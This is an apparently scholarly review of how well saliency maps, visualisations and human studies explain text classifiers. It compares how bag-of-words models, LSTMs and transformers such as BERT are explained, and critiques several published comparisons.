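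Some tests establish less than their names suggest, including one used in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026). The model first classifies a text with its own explanation as supporting material. It then rewrites the explanation to favour another label and classifies the text again with the new version. If the label changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that followed whatever supporting material it received would pass every time, even if its explanations had nothing to do with how it labels a text on its own.

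Training can improve self-explanations, at least by behavioural measures. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on one-word explanations of sentiment and topic labels. These explanations were chosen because they matched the effects of words on the predictions better than the models' own explanations did. The paper acknowledges that truly faithful explanations are not available as training examples, so the models learn to report which words affect their output, but not how.

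### From behaviour to reasoning

If one edit changes the output of a fixed classifier, the output depends on the edited words in that text. If the output stays the same, the classifier may still use those words, since deleting a redundant word may change nothing. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can show that a model gets the cases around a text wrong but can't confirm that it gets them all right, because nobody can label every possible variant. The same limit applies to word replacements like those that Constantinescu and colleagues made in tweets.

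Classifiers can agree on every tested text and still compute their outputs differently. A table of word pairs, a recurrent network in which "not" pushes the state off its usual line, and a transformer that mixes "not" into its representation of "good" can all output −1.5 for "not good". Longer texts would distinguish the table from the other two, because it misses interactions between words farther apart than its window, but they might never distinguish the recurrent network from the transformer.

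Failures are just as ambiguous. Large language models still often answer as if "not" were absent. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer with and without negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports the same problem in moral judgements. On average, open-source models disagreed 71% of the time with statements that someone should carry out a questionable action, such as robbing a store, and 80% of the time with statements that the person should "NOT" do it.

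A language model can process the word "not" even when it often gets negated prompts wrong. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not". Llama 3.1 ranked the right answer first for 95.2% of the plain prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. Even so, adding "not" shifted its logits towards the right answer in 97.4% of the pairs. The shift was often too small to change which answer came first, so a test that recorded only the answers would have missed it.

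The logits did not show why the shift was too small, so Zhou and colleagues stopped attention in the later layers from bringing in information from other words. This raised accuracy on the negated prompts to 67.8%, which means those layers had been counteracting "not" by promoting familiar associations, such as "frog" after "amphibian".

They then looked for how the models get negation right and found two mechanisms. The models partly suppress words related to "amphibian" and partly build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes words like "mammal". Both mechanisms lead to the same answer, and only measurements and interventions inside the network showed that the second contributes more. Similarly, a developer who finds $D=-6$ in a sentiment classifier knows that it combines "not" with "good", but can't tell from that number whether "not" cancels the praise or the two words together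 act as a criticism.

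## Do highlighted words and other visualisations help people understand a classifier?

Developers usually view saliency scores, weights and hidden states as coloured text, word lists, scatter plots or diagrams. Any of these can mislead a reader even when the underlying numbers are right.

### What each display shows

The most common display colours each word by its saliency score. It works for all three kinds of classifier because it needs only one number per word. Many programs give the strongest colour to the largest score in each text. If the largest score is 3.0 in one review and 0.03 in another, both reviews contain a word in full red, although no word in the second mattered much. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, avoided this by dividing every score by 0.405, the largest in their data, so that each colour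 represented the same score in every text.

Highlighting can also hide the direction of a word's effect. In the worked example of a linear classifier, "stand" contributed 1.2 to the fairness score of "we stand against all forms of injustice", and "against" contributed −1.2. Colouring by absolute value gives the two words the same shade. Colouring only the evidence for the predicted label, cheating, leaves "stand" blank, as if the classifier had ignored it. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, describes an e-mail from an atheism newsgroup that a classifier had labelled as Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "seminary", but not "atheism", which counted against that label. People who saw the highlighting wrongly guessed that the classifier had chosen atheism.

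A list of top words summarises the whole classifier. For a linear bag-of-words model, the list can use the exact weights. An LSTM or transformer can give a word a different score in every text, so a list has to average the scores. In the earlier example, occlusion gives "good" a score of 2 on its own and −1 in "not good", and the average of 0.5 is wrong for both texts.

Word clouds print higher-scoring words in larger type. *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2022) includes one cloud for each label of an LSTM that detects toxic comments. The largest word in the toxic cloud is "stupid", with an influence score of 0.31, and the largest in the clean cloud is "the", with 0.04. Each cloud has its own scale, so a reader who compares type sizes across the two will greatly overestimate the influence of "the". The toxic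 cloud does reveal a likely shortcut, since its second-highest word is a politician's surname, with 0.28.

Scatter plots made with t-SNE or UMAP show word or text vectors as points in a plane. t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, first turns the distances between the original vectors $x$ into probabilities that point $i$ would choose point $j$ as its neighbour:

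$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It then arranges the points in the plane so that a similar set of probabilities matches these as closely as possible. The user sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program fits each $\sigma_i$ to it. Suppose neighbours are 1 apart in one cluster and 10 apart in another. With $\sigma$ at 1 and 10 respectively, the exponent is −0.5 in both, so the two clusters come out about the same size. Distances between clusters are also unreliable, because points 20$\sigma$ away and points 50$\sigma$ away both have a probability of practically zero, and the plot preserves almost none of the difference.

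Martin Wattenberg and colleagues showed in 2016 that t-SNE can produce clusters from random data if the perplexity is very low. UMAP, a faster method from 2018, has similar settings for the number of neighbours and for how tightly points may pack together. A cluster is more trustworthy if it remains when these settings change and also appears in the distances measured before the projection.

Researchers can make such plots for any of the three kinds of classifier, as Constantinescu and colleagues did with embeddings in their comparison. But the plots do not always show what the classifier learned. TF-IDF vectors are computed before a linear model is trained, so a plot of them contains no information about the model's weights. In a network's last layer, clusters that match the labels are expected because training pushes texts with different labels apart, and the plot does not show which words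 caused the separation.

LSTMVis, which Hendrik Strobelt and colleagues introduced in 2016, suits only recurrent networks. It plots the values of the network's hidden units over a text. The user selects a phrase, and the tool finds the units that stay above a threshold throughout it, then searches for other passages where the same units do so. Some units will match by chance. If each of 1,000 units were above the threshold at a random half of all positions, about 62 would stay above it through any four-word phrase.

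BertViz, which Jesse Vig released in 2019, draws a transformer's attention weights as lines between tokens. For a sentence of 20 tokens plus two special tokens, BERT-base computes 69,696 attention weights across its 144 heads, so a user who looks through them all will probably find a pattern that seems meaningful, whether or not it affected the label.

The Language Interpretability Tool, which Ian Tenney and colleagues at Google released in 2020, shows saliency maps, scatter plots and attention diagrams in a browser. Users can also edit a text and watch the prediction change, or compare two models side by side. Developers can connect any classifier, but displays that need gradients or attention weights work only if the model has them.

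| Display | Bag-of-words | LSTM | Transformer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | yes | yes | yes | misleading colour scale, hidden signs |
| List of top words | yes, with exact weights if linear | yes, with averages | yes, with averages | loss of context |
| t-SNE or UMAP plot | yes | yes | yes | clusters and distances that depend on settings |
| LSTMVis | no | yes | no | chance matches among many units |
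| BertViz | no | no | yes | mistaking attention for reasons |
| Language Interpretability Tool | yes | yes | yes | those of the chosen display |

### How people read highlights

People can misread a saliency map even if its colours are accurate. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with coloured words. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so if anything else systematically affected the ratings, the effect had to come from the readers.

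Colour strength had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, which suggests that people's own views of what should matter influenced their ratings. One participant rated a full stop only 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they could not see why it would be important. Ratings also depended on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence, so the same shade could seem more or less important depending on the words around it.

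Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 new participants and real integrated-gradients scores for English reviews. Word length distorted the ratings in all three experiments, while a word's position in the sentence distorted them only in the German one.

The third experiment also tested two remedies. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, since a long word no longer gets a larger coloured area, but the effect of rank remained. The other remedy adjusted the colours to cancel the errors that a statistical model predicted. It stopped ratings from drifting during the session, but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

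Neighbouring words also affect how important a highlighted word seems. Jacovi and colleagues ran a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, with random colours for 64 people and SHAP scores for 36. With random colours, a left-hand neighbour in the same phrase pulled a word's rating towards its own score, so a dark "New" could make a paler "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours pushed ratings the other way. With SHAP scores, the pull came from the right-hand neighbour instead. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in both versions people did not read each word's colour separately.

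### Agreeing with an explanation

The largest survey to include explanations of both an LSTM and a transformer measured whether people found the highlighted words relevant. Ventura and colleagues showed 108 people 20 texts, each with two sets of highlighted words. Altering one set strongly affected the prediction, while altering the other had almost no effect. Participants judged each set "very relevant", "relevant" or "not relevant", which gave 4,320 judgments. On average, these judgments closely matched the sets' measured effect on the prediction, and participants agreed fairly well (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Nearly four fifths of participants rated the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for ease of understanding.

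The survey used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the influential words were often ones a person would have chosen anyway. Participants could recognise them by asking which words fit the label, without learning anything about the classifier. About three quarters of the participants described themselves as expert users of machine learning, so the results may not apply to the general public. The survey also does not compare the two architectures, since BERT sorted news by topic and the LSTM detected toxic comments.

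### Predicting what the classifier will do

In a stricter test, people predict a classifier's output, including its mistakes. Nguyen showed crowdworkers texts with 10 or 20 highlighted words and had them guess the label that a feedforward network, which has neither recurrence nor attention, had given each text. The 445 workers who saw film reviews and the 406 who saw posts about Christianity or atheism made 15,300 guesses in all.

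On the film reviews, workers were right 52.2% of the time with randomly chosen highlights, 85.1% with LIME or gradients and 86.8% with occlusion. On the posts, they were right 61.6% of the time with random highlights and 74% to 79% with the real methods. The gain over random highlights was largest where the network was wrong. When it had labelled a favourable review unfavourable, workers guessed correctly 36% of the time with ten random highlights and 78% with ten from occlusion. Explanations that did better in word-removal tests also tended to help people more, though on film reviews the correlation was at most 0.37.

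When people are asked to predict a classifier's label, highlighted words can give away the answer. If "hilarious" is highlighted because it supported the predicted label, the label was probably "favourable". Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, raise this objection to several earlier studies and test people on texts shown without explanations. Their text classifier was a bidirectional LSTM that labelled sentences from film reviews. Students with some training in computer science or statistics studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the labels of new sentences. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In a second test, they predicted the label of an edited sentence before and after seeing an explanation of the original. Half of the classifier's labels in the tests were wrong, so guessing the true label would not help.

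Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 39 test sessions, about half of them on text and the rest on a table of personal data. The text results below combine both kinds of test. People averaged 62.7% before seeing explanations. The prototype method compares a text with a similar training example, the decision-boundary method shows edits that would change the label, and the composite combines all four methods.

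| Explanation | Average rating, 1 to 7 | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 (±9.6) |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 (±11.1) |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 (±9.7) |
| Anchors | 3.86 | +1.7 (±9.4) |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 (±13.3) |

No method clearly helped on text, although the intervals are wide enough to include a useful gain or a loss. On the tabular data, LIME raised people's accuracy by 11.3 points. People rated LIME highest on text, but their ratings did not predict whether they would be right about the edited sentences.

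One sentence illustrates why the explanations failed. The LSTM labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but labelled it negative when three words were changed to "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". Anchors gave "bittersweet" as sufficient for the positive label, but didn't show what would happen without it. LIME gave each of the five words it listed a weight below 0.04, too small to suggest that changing three of them would reverse the label. After people saw the explanations, only 7 of their 13 predictions were correct.

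In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let people experiment with the classifier. Participants guessed whether it would label a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence, with the new output shown on screen as they edited. They saw explanations for 20 practice reviews but not for 10 test reviews. The table gives results for a logistic regression on single words, with and without its coefficients shown as highlights.

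| Measure | No explanation | Coefficients shown in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Labels guessed correctly | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Practice: labels changed by editing | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Practice: average drop in confidence | 8.0 points | 21.3 points |
| Test: labels changed by editing | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Test: average drop in confidence | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

People used the coefficients well while they could see them, but remembered only a little afterwards. They hardly improved at guessing the label, perhaps because guessing requires weighing all the words at once, while editing the text requires knowing only a few influential ones.

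For a BERT classifier trained on the same reviews, maps from common methods such as LIME and integrated gradients did not help people lower its confidence in the test, but coefficients from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did. The linear model calculates its labels differently from BERT, so its coefficients don't show how BERT calculates its labels. But the edits worked on BERT itself, so the coefficients picked out words that affected BERT's output across many reviews. A map for one review may be less useful because its scores may not apply to the next review.

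### Making better decisions

People may be able to predict a classifier's output without making better decisions with it. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) tested three uses of explanations, all with convolutional networks. Participants chose the better of two networks from each network's highlights, guessed the predicted label from the highlighted words alone, and tried to find the true label when the network was unsure. The 367 participants for Amazon reviews were crowdworkers, and the 121 for scientific abstracts were mostly students and graduates in the relevant fields.

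Confident answers scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and less confident answers scored 0.5 or −0.5. Each cell gives the average score for Amazon reviews, then for abstracts.

| Highlights | Choosing the better network | Guessing the predicted label | Finding the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
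| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |

LIME worked very well for guessing the predicted label but did not help with the other two tasks. In the last task, participants saw the network's label and probabilities but not the text. With LIME on Amazon reviews, their average score was 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. Random highlights led to almost the same scores (0.53 and −0.43), so people seem to have followed the network's label regardless of what was highlighted. When choosing between networks, they tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text.

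Highlights can do more when people find the task hard. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked crowdworkers to identify fake hotel reviews, a task on which people do little better than chance. A linear SVM on single words was 86.3% accurate and BERT 90.9%. In the first experiment, 480 people each labelled 20 reviews without help, most after a short tutorial based on the SVM. People who took a tutorial were about 60% accurate, better than those who didn't, but the difference was statistically reliable for only two of the five tutorials. The tutorial combining written guidelines with selected examples was not one of those two, though 90% of the people who took it called it useful.

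In the second experiment, another 480 people took that tutorial and then got different kinds of help while they labelled reviews. Highlights in a single colour did not reliably improve their accuracy. Highlights in two colours, green for signs of a genuine review and red for signs of a fake one, raised it to about 70%. Adding the SVM's label, the guidelines and a statement of the SVM's accuracy did not reliably raise it further. With two colours, people could estimate the SVM's label by comparing the red and green words, so their accuracy could improve even if they didn't understand why those words matter. Participants in earlier interviews had struggled to understand this, and one had memorised that "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

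In a third experiment, people performed better with tutorials and explanations from the SVM than with those from BERT, even though BERT was more accurate. One reason may be that a word has the same weight in the SVM every time it occurs, so people can apply what they learn from one review to the next. Lai and colleagues also found that LIME's explanations of BERT helped more than BERT's attention weights. However, the LIME highlights had two colours and the attention highlights had one, so the difference may not be due to the method alone.

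Better average accuracy can also hide a growing dependence on the classifier. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021, using sentiment and law-exam questions, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. People were more accurate with the system than alone, but explanations did not improve their accuracy further.

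## Is one kind of classifier explained better than the others?

Four studies compare kinds of classifier directly, and they reach different conclusions. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) call a convolutional network more explainable than a bag-of-words SVM. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) found that explanation methods agree with one another least on neural networks. Atanasova and colleagues found that a convolutional network gave the most faithful explanations, while BERT's explanations most closely matched human reasons. Constantinescu and colleagues judged BERT the most interpretable of their three classifiers and fastText the least.

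These researchers mean different things by a good explanation, and the classifiers they compare differ in more than architecture. The convolutional networks in two of the studies apply each filter across the text, a few adjacent words at a time, and keep only its strongest response.

### Sensible words and accurate explanations

Arras and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and a TF-IDF-based SVM to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. All four classifiers were 79.8% to 80.2% accurate, so differences in accuracy hardly affect the comparison. They computed saliency scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which for a linear SVM gives each word its exact contribution plus a share of the intercept.

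To compare the classifiers, they devised an "explanatory power index". It condenses each post into a summary vector by weighting every word vector $x_t$ with the word's relevance $R_t$:

$$d=\sum_t R_t\,x_t$$

The networks use 300-entry vectors from word2vec, a method that learns word vectors from unlabelled text. In the SVM each word has its own slot, so the summary is a list of relevance scores. A nearest-neighbour vote then predicts the topic of half the posts from the most similar summaries in the other half. The index is the accuracy of these predictions. A finer version for the networks uses a separate relevance score for every entry of every word vector. The table compares the SVM with the network whose filters cover two words.

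| Weights in the summary | Network | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |
| based on word rarity (TF-IDF) | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
| one relevance score per word | 0.7847 | 0.7978 |
| one relevance score per vector entry | 0.8076 | – |

The network's lead over the SVM, 0.8076 to 0.7978, is significant only at the 0.10 level. It also depends on having 300 scores for each word, too many for a person to read. With one score per word, as in a highlighted text, the SVM is ahead. However, the network gained more from single relevance scores, which raised its index by 16 points over equal weights, compared with 13 for the SVM.

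A more serious problem with the index is that a useless explanation can score well, because the relevance scores explain the predicted topic. If they contained no information except that topic, posts with the same predicted topic would have identical summaries, and the vote would return the predicted topic. Since that topic is right about 80% of the time, the explanation would score about 0.80, close to the best results for both classifiers.

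A network whose filters cover only one word also scored higher than the SVM, at 0.8045 with the finer version. It ignores word order, which makes it a kind of bag-of-words classifier, so word order cannot explain its advantage. The pre-trained word vectors are a more likely cause. They also let the networks use words that never occurred in the training posts, such as "weightlessness", which the SVM has to ignore.

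Arras and colleagues also compare the words with the highest scores for each topic. The network's list for space begins with "spacecraft" and "orbit". The SVM's list for space includes the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho", and its list for medicine includes "she". They consider the network's lists better explanations. But the SVM's scores are exact, and the names were useful for classifying the training data, where 79% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in posts about space. The list correctly exposes a shortcut, as a developer would want it to. This suggests that the SVM relies on worse evidence than the network, but not that its decisions are harder to explain.

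*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) blurs the same distinction. It explains film-review classifiers by the concepts they use, and finds a single important concept per label in an LSTM. It concludes that accurate models like RoBERTa give very good explanations and that LSTMs do not, on the grounds that a model that predicts badly must be using bad concepts. But if the LSTM does use one concept per label, a one-concept explanation is accurate, and easier to understand than a longer one.

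### The moral-value tweets

Constantinescu's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology compares an LSTM, BERT and fastText on 11 labels. The average F1 score was 0.50 for the LSTM, 0.67 for BERT and 0.57 for fastText. Constantinescu judged interpretability by reading LIME maps, looking at plots of word and text vectors, and replacing words in tweets.

Constantinescu and colleagues picked one frequent word for each label and read the LIME maps of tweets that contained it, some with the word's usual label and others with an unrelated one. The LSTM nearly always highlighted that word, while BERT spread its weight over several, and they counted this in BERT's favour. However, choosing tweets this way gives an advantage to a classifier that uses more than the obvious word. The thesis also has no scoring scheme or second reader, and it does not report how many of the 35,000 tweets they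 read.

The paper defines interpretability as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, and by that definition the LSTM arguably did better. When the LSTM's predictions were unexpected, the paper reports that "looking at the word weights explained everything". LIME was less successful in the paper's worked example for BERT. BERT gave one tweet a probability of 0.86 for loyalty, and LIME attributed 0.41 of that to the word "unification". Deleting the word should have reduced the probability to 0.45 and left loyalty as the prediction. Instead, BERT predicted care and "non-moral", and LIME counted "prejudice" towards care, having previously counted it towards loyalty.

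FastText came last because its maps had low weights and sometimes highlighted words such as "who", "at" and "the". Yet it is the only one of the three whose word contributions a developer can calculate exactly, without LIME. The thesis describes removing stop words before training, so FastText should not have learned scores for the highlighted stop words. Either some text skipped this step or the highlights were noise from LIME. *The Quarrel of Local Post-hoc Explainers for Moral Values Classification* later compared several explanation methods on this kind of task and found that most of them agreed only loosely, so LIME's explanations alone are weak evidence about any of these classifiers.

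The plots do not allow a fair comparison either. The LSTM and fastText plots show frequent single words, arranged by t-SNE, while the BERT plot shows 10,000 whole tweets, arranged by UMAP. Clear clusters of tweets in one plot and mixed words in another could result from these differences alone.

In the best-known result of the word-replacement experiment, BERT correctly labelled "we stand against all forms of injustice" as fairness, and Constantinescu and colleagues concluded that it alone seemed to understand negation properly. However, the stop words they removed may have included "against". They used the package spaCy, whose stop list very likely contains "against", "all", "of" and "not". The English list from Snowball, a widely used text-processing project, contains all four. If the test sentence was cleaned in the same way as the training tweets, all three classifiers received something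 like "stand forms injustice". BERT then chose the right label without "against" in its input, perhaps because "stand" and "injustice" often occur together in tweets about fairness. Even if "against" did reach the classifiers, one sentence is not enough to establish how they treat negation.

The LSTM was also a poor representative of its kind. Its hidden state had 15 entries, and it scored below fastText, with an F1 on subversion of 0.17 compared with 0.44 for fastText and 0.50 for BERT. A larger or better-tuned LSTM might have produced quite different maps.

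Another comparison depends on the probability threshold at which each model outputs a label. In a test set of about 3,500 tweets, BERT labelled 94 tweets with both "non-moral" and a moral value, the LSTM 235 and fastText 400. BERT output a label at a probability of 0.5 or more, the LSTM at 0.4 or more and fastText at 0.25 or more. A lower threshold produces more labels per tweet, which could explain why BERT had the fewest of these tweets and fastText the most.

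### Agreement between classifiers and methods

Lai and colleagues measured how much the most important words overlap, not which explanations are good. They used two linear SVMs, XGBoost (a classifier that adds up many small decision trees), an LSTM with attention, and BERT. For each classifier, they measured importance with LIME, SHAP and a built-in measure. The built-in measure was coefficient size for the SVMs, the improvement in fit from splitting on a word for XGBoost, and attention weights for the LSTM and BERT.

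They measure similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The following examples are calculated from the ten most important words they print for one favourable restaurant review.

| Classifiers | Built-in importance | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| SVM and LSTM | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| SVM and BERT | 0.05 | 0.18 |

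The built-in lists for the SVM and BERT share only "quick". BERT's list includes a full stop, while the SVM's includes "fresh" and "favorite". On average across the test sets, the SVM and XGBoost are also more like each other than either is like a neural network, and LIME makes classifiers look more alike than built-in measures do. Lai and colleagues suggest that LIME has this effect because it depends only on a classifier's outputs, not on its internal workings.

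Low overlap between two classifiers does not mean either is badly explained. On sentences from film reviews, BERT was 92.2% accurate and the SVM 80.8%, so BERT must have used something the SVM missed. Two classifiers can also reach the same label for different reasons. In the task of detecting fake hotel reviews, overlap was no higher when the SVM and the LSTM agreed on the label than when they disagreed.

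Comparing methods on the same classifier is more relevant. In the restaurant review, LIME and the built-in measure shared nine of ten words for XGBoost, five each for the SVM and the LSTM, and one for BERT. Across the test sets, methods agreed least on the neural networks, and agreement between LIME and SHAP was especially low. On the fake hotel reviews, agreement for BERT was close to what random lists would give.

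Some of this comes from the methods. Attention weights are a doubtful measure of importance, which lowers agreement for the LSTM and BERT but not for the SVM. SHAP also used a different algorithm for each kind of classifier. The algorithm for linear models can calculate contributions directly, while the one for neural networks approximates them from gradients. A disagreement between LIME and SHAP on BERT may therefore come from errors in the approximation.

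The SVM outputs only a label, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME a probability of 0.999 or 0.001 instead of a graded score. Suppose a review has an SVM score of 3, and two of its words contribute 1.0 and 0.2. Removing either word leaves the probability at 0.999, which doesn't show which word contributes more. This setting probably lowered the agreement between LIME and the other methods on the SVM, but that agreement was still generally higher than on the LSTM. The difference between linear and neural classifiers is therefore unlikely to be just an effect of the experiment's settings.

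Overlap also tended to fall as texts got longer, partly because random selections overlap less in longer texts. Two random selections of five words share 1.25 words on average in a 20-word text, but about 0.2 in a 135-word text. These are the average lengths of the film-review sentences and restaurant reviews in the study. A low overlap on long texts should therefore be compared with the chance level for that length.

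### Five measured properties

Atanasova and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They applied nine versions of six saliency methods to BERT, a convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM, training five copies of each. The tasks were e-SNLI sentence pairs, long film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. They measured five properties:

- **Human agreement** is how well the scores rank the words that people marked, measured by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.
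- **Confidence indication** is how accurately a logistic regression can predict the classifier's confidence from the saliency scores for the different labels.
- **Faithfulness** is how quickly performance falls when the experimenter masks the top 10% of tokens, then the top 20%, and so on.
- **Rationale consistency** is the correlation between differences in two networks' internal activations on a text and differences in their saliency scores.
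- **Dataset consistency** is the same correlation for two texts in one network.

The table gives human agreement and faithfulness for gradient times input, reduced to one score per token with the L2 norm. This method was the best or second best overall in most cases. The last column is the area under the performance curve as masking increases, and a lower value means a more faithful ranking.

| Texts | Classifier | F1 | Human agreement | Area |
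|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | BERT | 0.892 | 0.624 | 37.1 |
| | convolutional | 0.768 | 0.580 | 31.6 |
| | LSTM | 0.793 | 0.511 | 38.0 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.856 | 0.193 | 50.2 |
| | convolutional | 0.773 | 0.113 | 49.2 |
| | LSTM | 0.567 | 0.110 | 36.0 |
| Tweets | BERT | 0.781 | 0.774 | 37.0 |
| | convolutional | 0.730 | 0.774 | 35.9 |
| | LSTM | 0.727 | 0.697 | 36.8 |

With most methods, BERT's explanations agree best with the words people marked in sentence pairs and film reviews. The clearest exception is gradient times input averaged over the vector entries, which scores 0.435 for the convolutional network and 0.356 for BERT on sentence pairs. On tweets, the plain gradient scores 0.816 for the convolutional network, above BERT's best of 0.774. A random ranking already scores 0.573 on tweets, because people marked about half the words in each one.

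Some of the LSTM's agreement with people does not come from what it learned from the labels. On sentence pairs, the gradient of an untrained LSTM scored 0.411 for agreement with people, compared with 0.297 for a random ranking, and training raised the score only to 0.502. For BERT, training raised the score from 0.255 to 0.615.

On faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues state that the convolutional network did best for seven of the nine methods. In their detailed scores, it has the lowest area for six methods on sentence pairs, four on tweets and none on film reviews, where the LSTM has the lowest area for all nine.

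The LSTM's explanations look faithful on film reviews because a weak classifier has little performance to lose. The LSTM started with an F1 of 0.567, and always guessing the same label gives 0.333, so its area could hardly fall outside the range from 33 to 57, however good or bad the ranking. BERT started at 0.856, so its area could be anywhere from about 33 to 86.

The same problem affects the sentence pairs, where the convolutional network had the lowest F1. Dividing each area by the starting F1 removes nearly all of the difference, giving 41.1 for the convolutional network and 41.5 for BERT. Subtracting the F1 of a constant guess first, about 0.167, restores some of it. The convolutional network then keeps on average 25% of its F1 above that level, and BERT keeps 28%. On film reviews, the LSTM is still far ahead after this second correction, perhaps because any disturbance destroys what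 little it learned. A random order for each classifier would help to settle this, but Atanasova and colleagues report only one random result per dataset.

The ranking of the classifiers can also depend on how confident they are. When sampled Shapley values were used to predict confidence on sentence pairs, the average error was 0.071 for BERT, 0.103 for the convolutional network and 0.118 for the LSTM. BERT is nearly always very confident, so always guessing high confidence would give a small error. After Atanasova and colleagues repeated the less confident examples until all levels of confidence were equally common, BERT had the largest error, at 0.158, compared with 0.133 for the convolutional network and 0.131 for the LSTM.

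The convolutional network had the highest rationale consistency on all three datasets, with 0.819 on sentence pairs compared with 0.700 for the LSTM and 0.519 for BERT. But random saliency scores got 0.426 for this network on film reviews, where its best result was 0.585. The activations also differed, coming only from the output used for prediction in the LSTM and from an average over layers in the other networks. No classifier was clearly best on dataset consistency, and the best method on sentence pairs scored between 0.399 and 0.415 for each classifier.

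Atanasova and colleagues then scale each property to between 0 and 1 and average all five. On sentence pairs, the best method scores 0.881 for the convolutional network, 0.820 for the LSTM and 0.809 for BERT. They do not state whether they scaled all the classifiers together or each one separately. If they scaled them separately, the best method for each classifier would get a 1 on a property even if its raw score was poor, so the averages could not rank the classifiers. The ranking also changes on tweets, where BERT has the highest average (0.754). The averages are therefore weak support for their suggestion that large, complex networks are harder to explain. They are better evidence for comparing explanation methods, which was the study's main aim.

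In two other studies from 2021, the answer also depended on the measure. In *DuTrust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested four sentiment models on Chinese texts with three explanation methods, and no model did best on every measure. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) compared networks that predict the next word instead of a label. Explanations of the transformer were the most plausible on all but one dataset, and those of the LSTM were usually nearly as plausible. Two refinements of the plain gradient almost always improved plausibility but did not always improve faithfulness.

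### Architecture, accuracy and training

None of the four comparisons varies the architecture alone.

| Study | Accuracy or F1 | Pre-training | Explanation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arras and colleagues | nearly equal | word vectors for the networks, none for the SVM | relevance propagation for all |
| Lai and colleagues | 75.9% to 92.2% on film-review sentences | whole network for BERT | different built-in measures and SHAP algorithms |
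| Atanasova and colleagues | 0.567 to 0.856 on film reviews | word vectors for two networks, whole network for BERT | the same nine for all |
| Constantinescu and colleagues | 0.50 to 0.67 | word vectors for the LSTM, whole network for BERT | LIME for all, but different plots |

Accuracy affects human agreement because people mark words that support the correct label. A classifier that gets a text wrong probably relied on other words, so a faithful map should differ from the marks. Atanasova and colleagues noticed that the more accurate classifiers tended to have higher human agreement. Accuracy doesn't fully explain agreement, though, because on sentence pairs the LSTM had a higher F1 than the convolutional network but lower human agreement.

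Pre-training may matter more than the way a network combines words. In the newsgroup experiment, a network that ignored word order produced sensible word lists because its word vectors came from a much larger collection of text. BERT had a pre-trained network as well as pre-trained vectors, so comparing it with an LSTM whose layers start with random weights tests the effects of pre-training and of how the network combines words together.

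Text length also affects the architectures differently. The film reviews that Atanasova and colleagues used average 835 tokens, compared with 27 for the sentence pairs and 21 for the tweets. They attribute the LSTM's low F1 on the reviews to this length. For BERT and the LSTM, saliency methods also did worst on the reviews. A ranking of classifiers on tweets may therefore not hold for long documents.

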